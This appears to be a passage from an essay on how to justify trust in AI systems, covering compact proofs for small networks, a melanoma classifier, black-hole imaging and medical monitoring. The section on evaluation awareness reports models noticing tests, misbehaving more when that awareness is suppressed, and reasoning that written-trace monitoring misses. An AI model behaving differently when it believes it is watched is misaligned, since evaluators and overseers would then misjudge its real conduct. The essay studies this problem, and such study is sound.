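The second strategy uses the fact that attention averages the contributions of the four numbers. For the input 5, 9, 40, 23, the proof uses simpler inputs with the same largest number and the same last number, such as 5, 5, 40, 23 and 9, 9, 40, 23. If the network is right about all these simpler inputs, it must be right about the original. The program therefore checks far fewer cases and takes about four million times less computation than running every input.

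The strategies that need less computation avoid even this by using more of the account, such as the finding that attention depends mainly on a number's size. The proof assumes that anything the account leaves out takes its worst possible value. Suppose a score is the sum of two parts, which are 0 and 10 for one input and 10 and 0 for another. The score is always 10, but someone who bounds the two parts separately can guarantee only that it is at least 0. This is why the third strategy guarantees only 70.2% accuracy for networks that are right almost every time.

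The proofs are valid even if the account is wrong, but a wrong account leads to a weak bound. Among proofs that needed similar amounts of compute, Gross and colleagues obtained tighter bounds for networks that fitted their simplified account better. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes compact proofs as a way to assess how accurate and simple a mechanistic explanation is. The same work can therefore support both a claim about reliability and a claim about mechanism.

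The main obstacle to applying the method to larger networks is that small unexplained errors accumulate. If nobody understands why these errors usually cancel out, the proof must assume that they all add up, which makes the bound useless. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) reports that researchers have extended the method to modular addition and related tasks, but had to write the proofs by hand. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) takes a more limited approach, proving that a mechanism found on one input persists for nearby inputs. It notes that exact verification methods scale poorly to attention layers.

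Even a perfect proof method could not establish the melanoma classifier's accuracy, because nobody has a formal rule that separates photographs of melanomas from photographs of healthy moles. Gross and colleagues could state a rule for the right answer in their task, and a probability for every input. A proof about the classifier might establish that small changes in brightness never alter its labels, but its accuracy on patients would still have to be estimated from biopsies.

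### Models that distinguish tests from ordinary use

Using a test result to predict how a system will behave outside the test assumes that the test itself does not change the system's behavior. Developers of language models can no longer take this for granted, because their models sometimes produce text saying that a situation looks like a test, and may behave better as a result. Researchers call this evaluation awareness.

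Fortune (2025) reports that Apollo Research, an outside organisation, tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 and found low rates of deception, but could not rule out that these rates were "at least partially driven by its evaluation awareness". More tests of the same kind could not rule this out either, because the model might recognise those as tests too.

Anthropic therefore intervened on the model's internal states. Hua explains in *Tim Hua's Shortform* that the researchers found directions in the model's activations using sparse autoencoder features and contrasting sentences, such as statements that a scenario is fictional or real. They then suppressed these directions. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* covers the effects in longer audits and in honeypots, which are situations designed to tempt a model into misbehaving. According to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested*,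 the model mentioned being tested much less often and in some cases misbehaved more.

Results for later models were similar but mostly modest. According to the Claude Opus 4.6 system card, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Claude Opus 4.6*, suppression modestly increased the model's cooperation with misuse and with harmful operator instructions, and had limited effects on other evaluations. In *Evaluation Awareness*, hugobowne's notes on the Claude Mythos Preview card describe the same pattern. Mythos Preview still misbehaved less under suppression than Opus 4.6 did without it. In its Claude Sonnet 5 card, Anthropic states that the model's internal representations seem largely to distinguish evaluations from real use, but that this has had only modest effects on behaviour so far.

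If suppressing the representation raises the rate of misbehaviour, ordinary tests may underestimate the rate in use. But the Opus 4.6 card offers another explanation. Checking whether a request is a test may be part of how the model recognises misuse, and it might do the same with real users. Suppression would then disable a safeguard that works in practice, and the original test result would be the better estimate. Comparing the model's responses to real and simulated misuse would help to decide between these explanations.

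A small effect is not fully reassuring either. According to thezvi, suppression reduced what the model wrote about being tested but had less effect on its unexpressed awareness. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* argues that Anthropic still underestimates evaluation awareness, partly because monitoring a model's written reasoning misses any reasoning it doesn't write down.

People can also detect a difference between tests and use without looking inside a system. In 2015, American regulators accused Volkswagen of programming diesel cars to reduce emissions fully only during official tests. Researchers had exposed the discrepancy by measuring exhaust on the road. A developer can likewise study a model's behaviour in real use, but only after releasing it, and by then serious harm may have occurred.

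### Trust without mechanisms

People have often had good reason to trust something before anyone knew how it worked. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before John Vane discovered in 1971 how it relieves pain. They had seen its effects in many patients, and trials can establish that a drug works without identifying its mechanism. The comparison with AI models partly holds, but developers frequently update models, whereas a drug's chemical composition stays the same between the trial and the pharmacy.

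Doboszewski and Elder (2026), in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, defend opaque methods in astronomy. The Event Horizon Telescope combines radio telescopes around the world to make images of black holes. Its data are so sparse and noisy that many different images fit them, so algorithms fill in the gaps using assumptions, such as how smooth the image should be. Analysis is also slow. The famous image published in 2019 used data from 2017, and one published in 2025 used data from 2021. Machine learning could speed this up.

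Doboszewski and Elder argue that astronomers should use opaque networks for this purpose only where other methods provide independent checks, and that such checks leave little need to explain the networks. If several methods with different assumptions produce the same ring, astronomers have reason to believe the ring is real. If the other methods are too slow to process all the data, astronomers can still use them to check a sample that resembles the rest.

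They do find one kind of opacity harmful. Astronomers interpret observations of Sagittarius A*, the black hole at the centre of our galaxy, using simulations of hot plasma in strong gravity, and they do not fully understand why these simulations succeed or fail. A network that relied on the simulations would inherit their errors. Studying the network's neurons would not remove those errors, and it would distract from the missing knowledge about the simulations and the plasma.

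Monitoring can also replace some knowledge of internals. Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, describes how hospitals can watch for a drop in performance after a change in patients or software, then retrain the model on new data. This works even if nobody knows why performance dropped. But in medicine, monitoring can be slow to reveal errors. A clinic that sees 100 patients a day and waits two weeks for biopsy results will have used the classifier 1,400 times before it learns the first result. Doctors also tend to biopsy only suspicious moles, so missed melanomas may stay out of the record for much longer.

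Updates are a further problem because a new version can give a different diagnosis for the same information. Hatherley uses the term "update opacity" for cases where users cannot understand how or why an update has changed a system. The old version's record is then weaker evidence about the new one. A hospital can test the new version from the beginning or use knowledge of what changed to decide which tests to repeat.

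### When to look inside

Knowledge of internals is unnecessary when people can test a model on every possible input, or will check each output before relying on it. People can establish that a network adds correctly on all 3,481 pairs of numbers by testing every pair, without knowing about the Pizza algorithm. When a network suggests a conjecture, mathematicians don't need to know how the network works, because they will accept the conjecture only if they can prove it.

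In ordinary medical use, knowledge of a model's internals is more often useful than necessary. A hospital that can sample its own patients, obtain correct diagnoses and recover from mistakes can establish how reliable a classifier is by testing it. Knowing how the classifier works may prompt the hospital to retest it, but the new results would then justify the reliability claim, even if the hospital's reason for retesting was wrong.

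The case for requiring knowledge of a model's internals is strongest when tests cannot cover the conditions that matter and a single error would be too harmful to risk learning from. This could be true of a language model that may behave differently outside tests, if its developers give it control of important systems. The developers would then need another reason to think the test results hold outside the tests, and an obvious place to look is how the model processes information indicating that it is being tested. They would need good evidence on that point, but not a complete account of the model.

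Independent safeguards can reduce even this need. On a radiotherapy machine like Therac-25, a physical limit on the dose would protect patients no matter how the software calculated it. Where no such limit is possible and interpretability methods are too unreliable to provide the missing evidence, a reliabilist should not make the wider reliability claim. The model might still be reliable, and on Goldman's view beliefs based on it could then be justified, but developers deciding whether to release it would have no adequate reason to think it is reliable.
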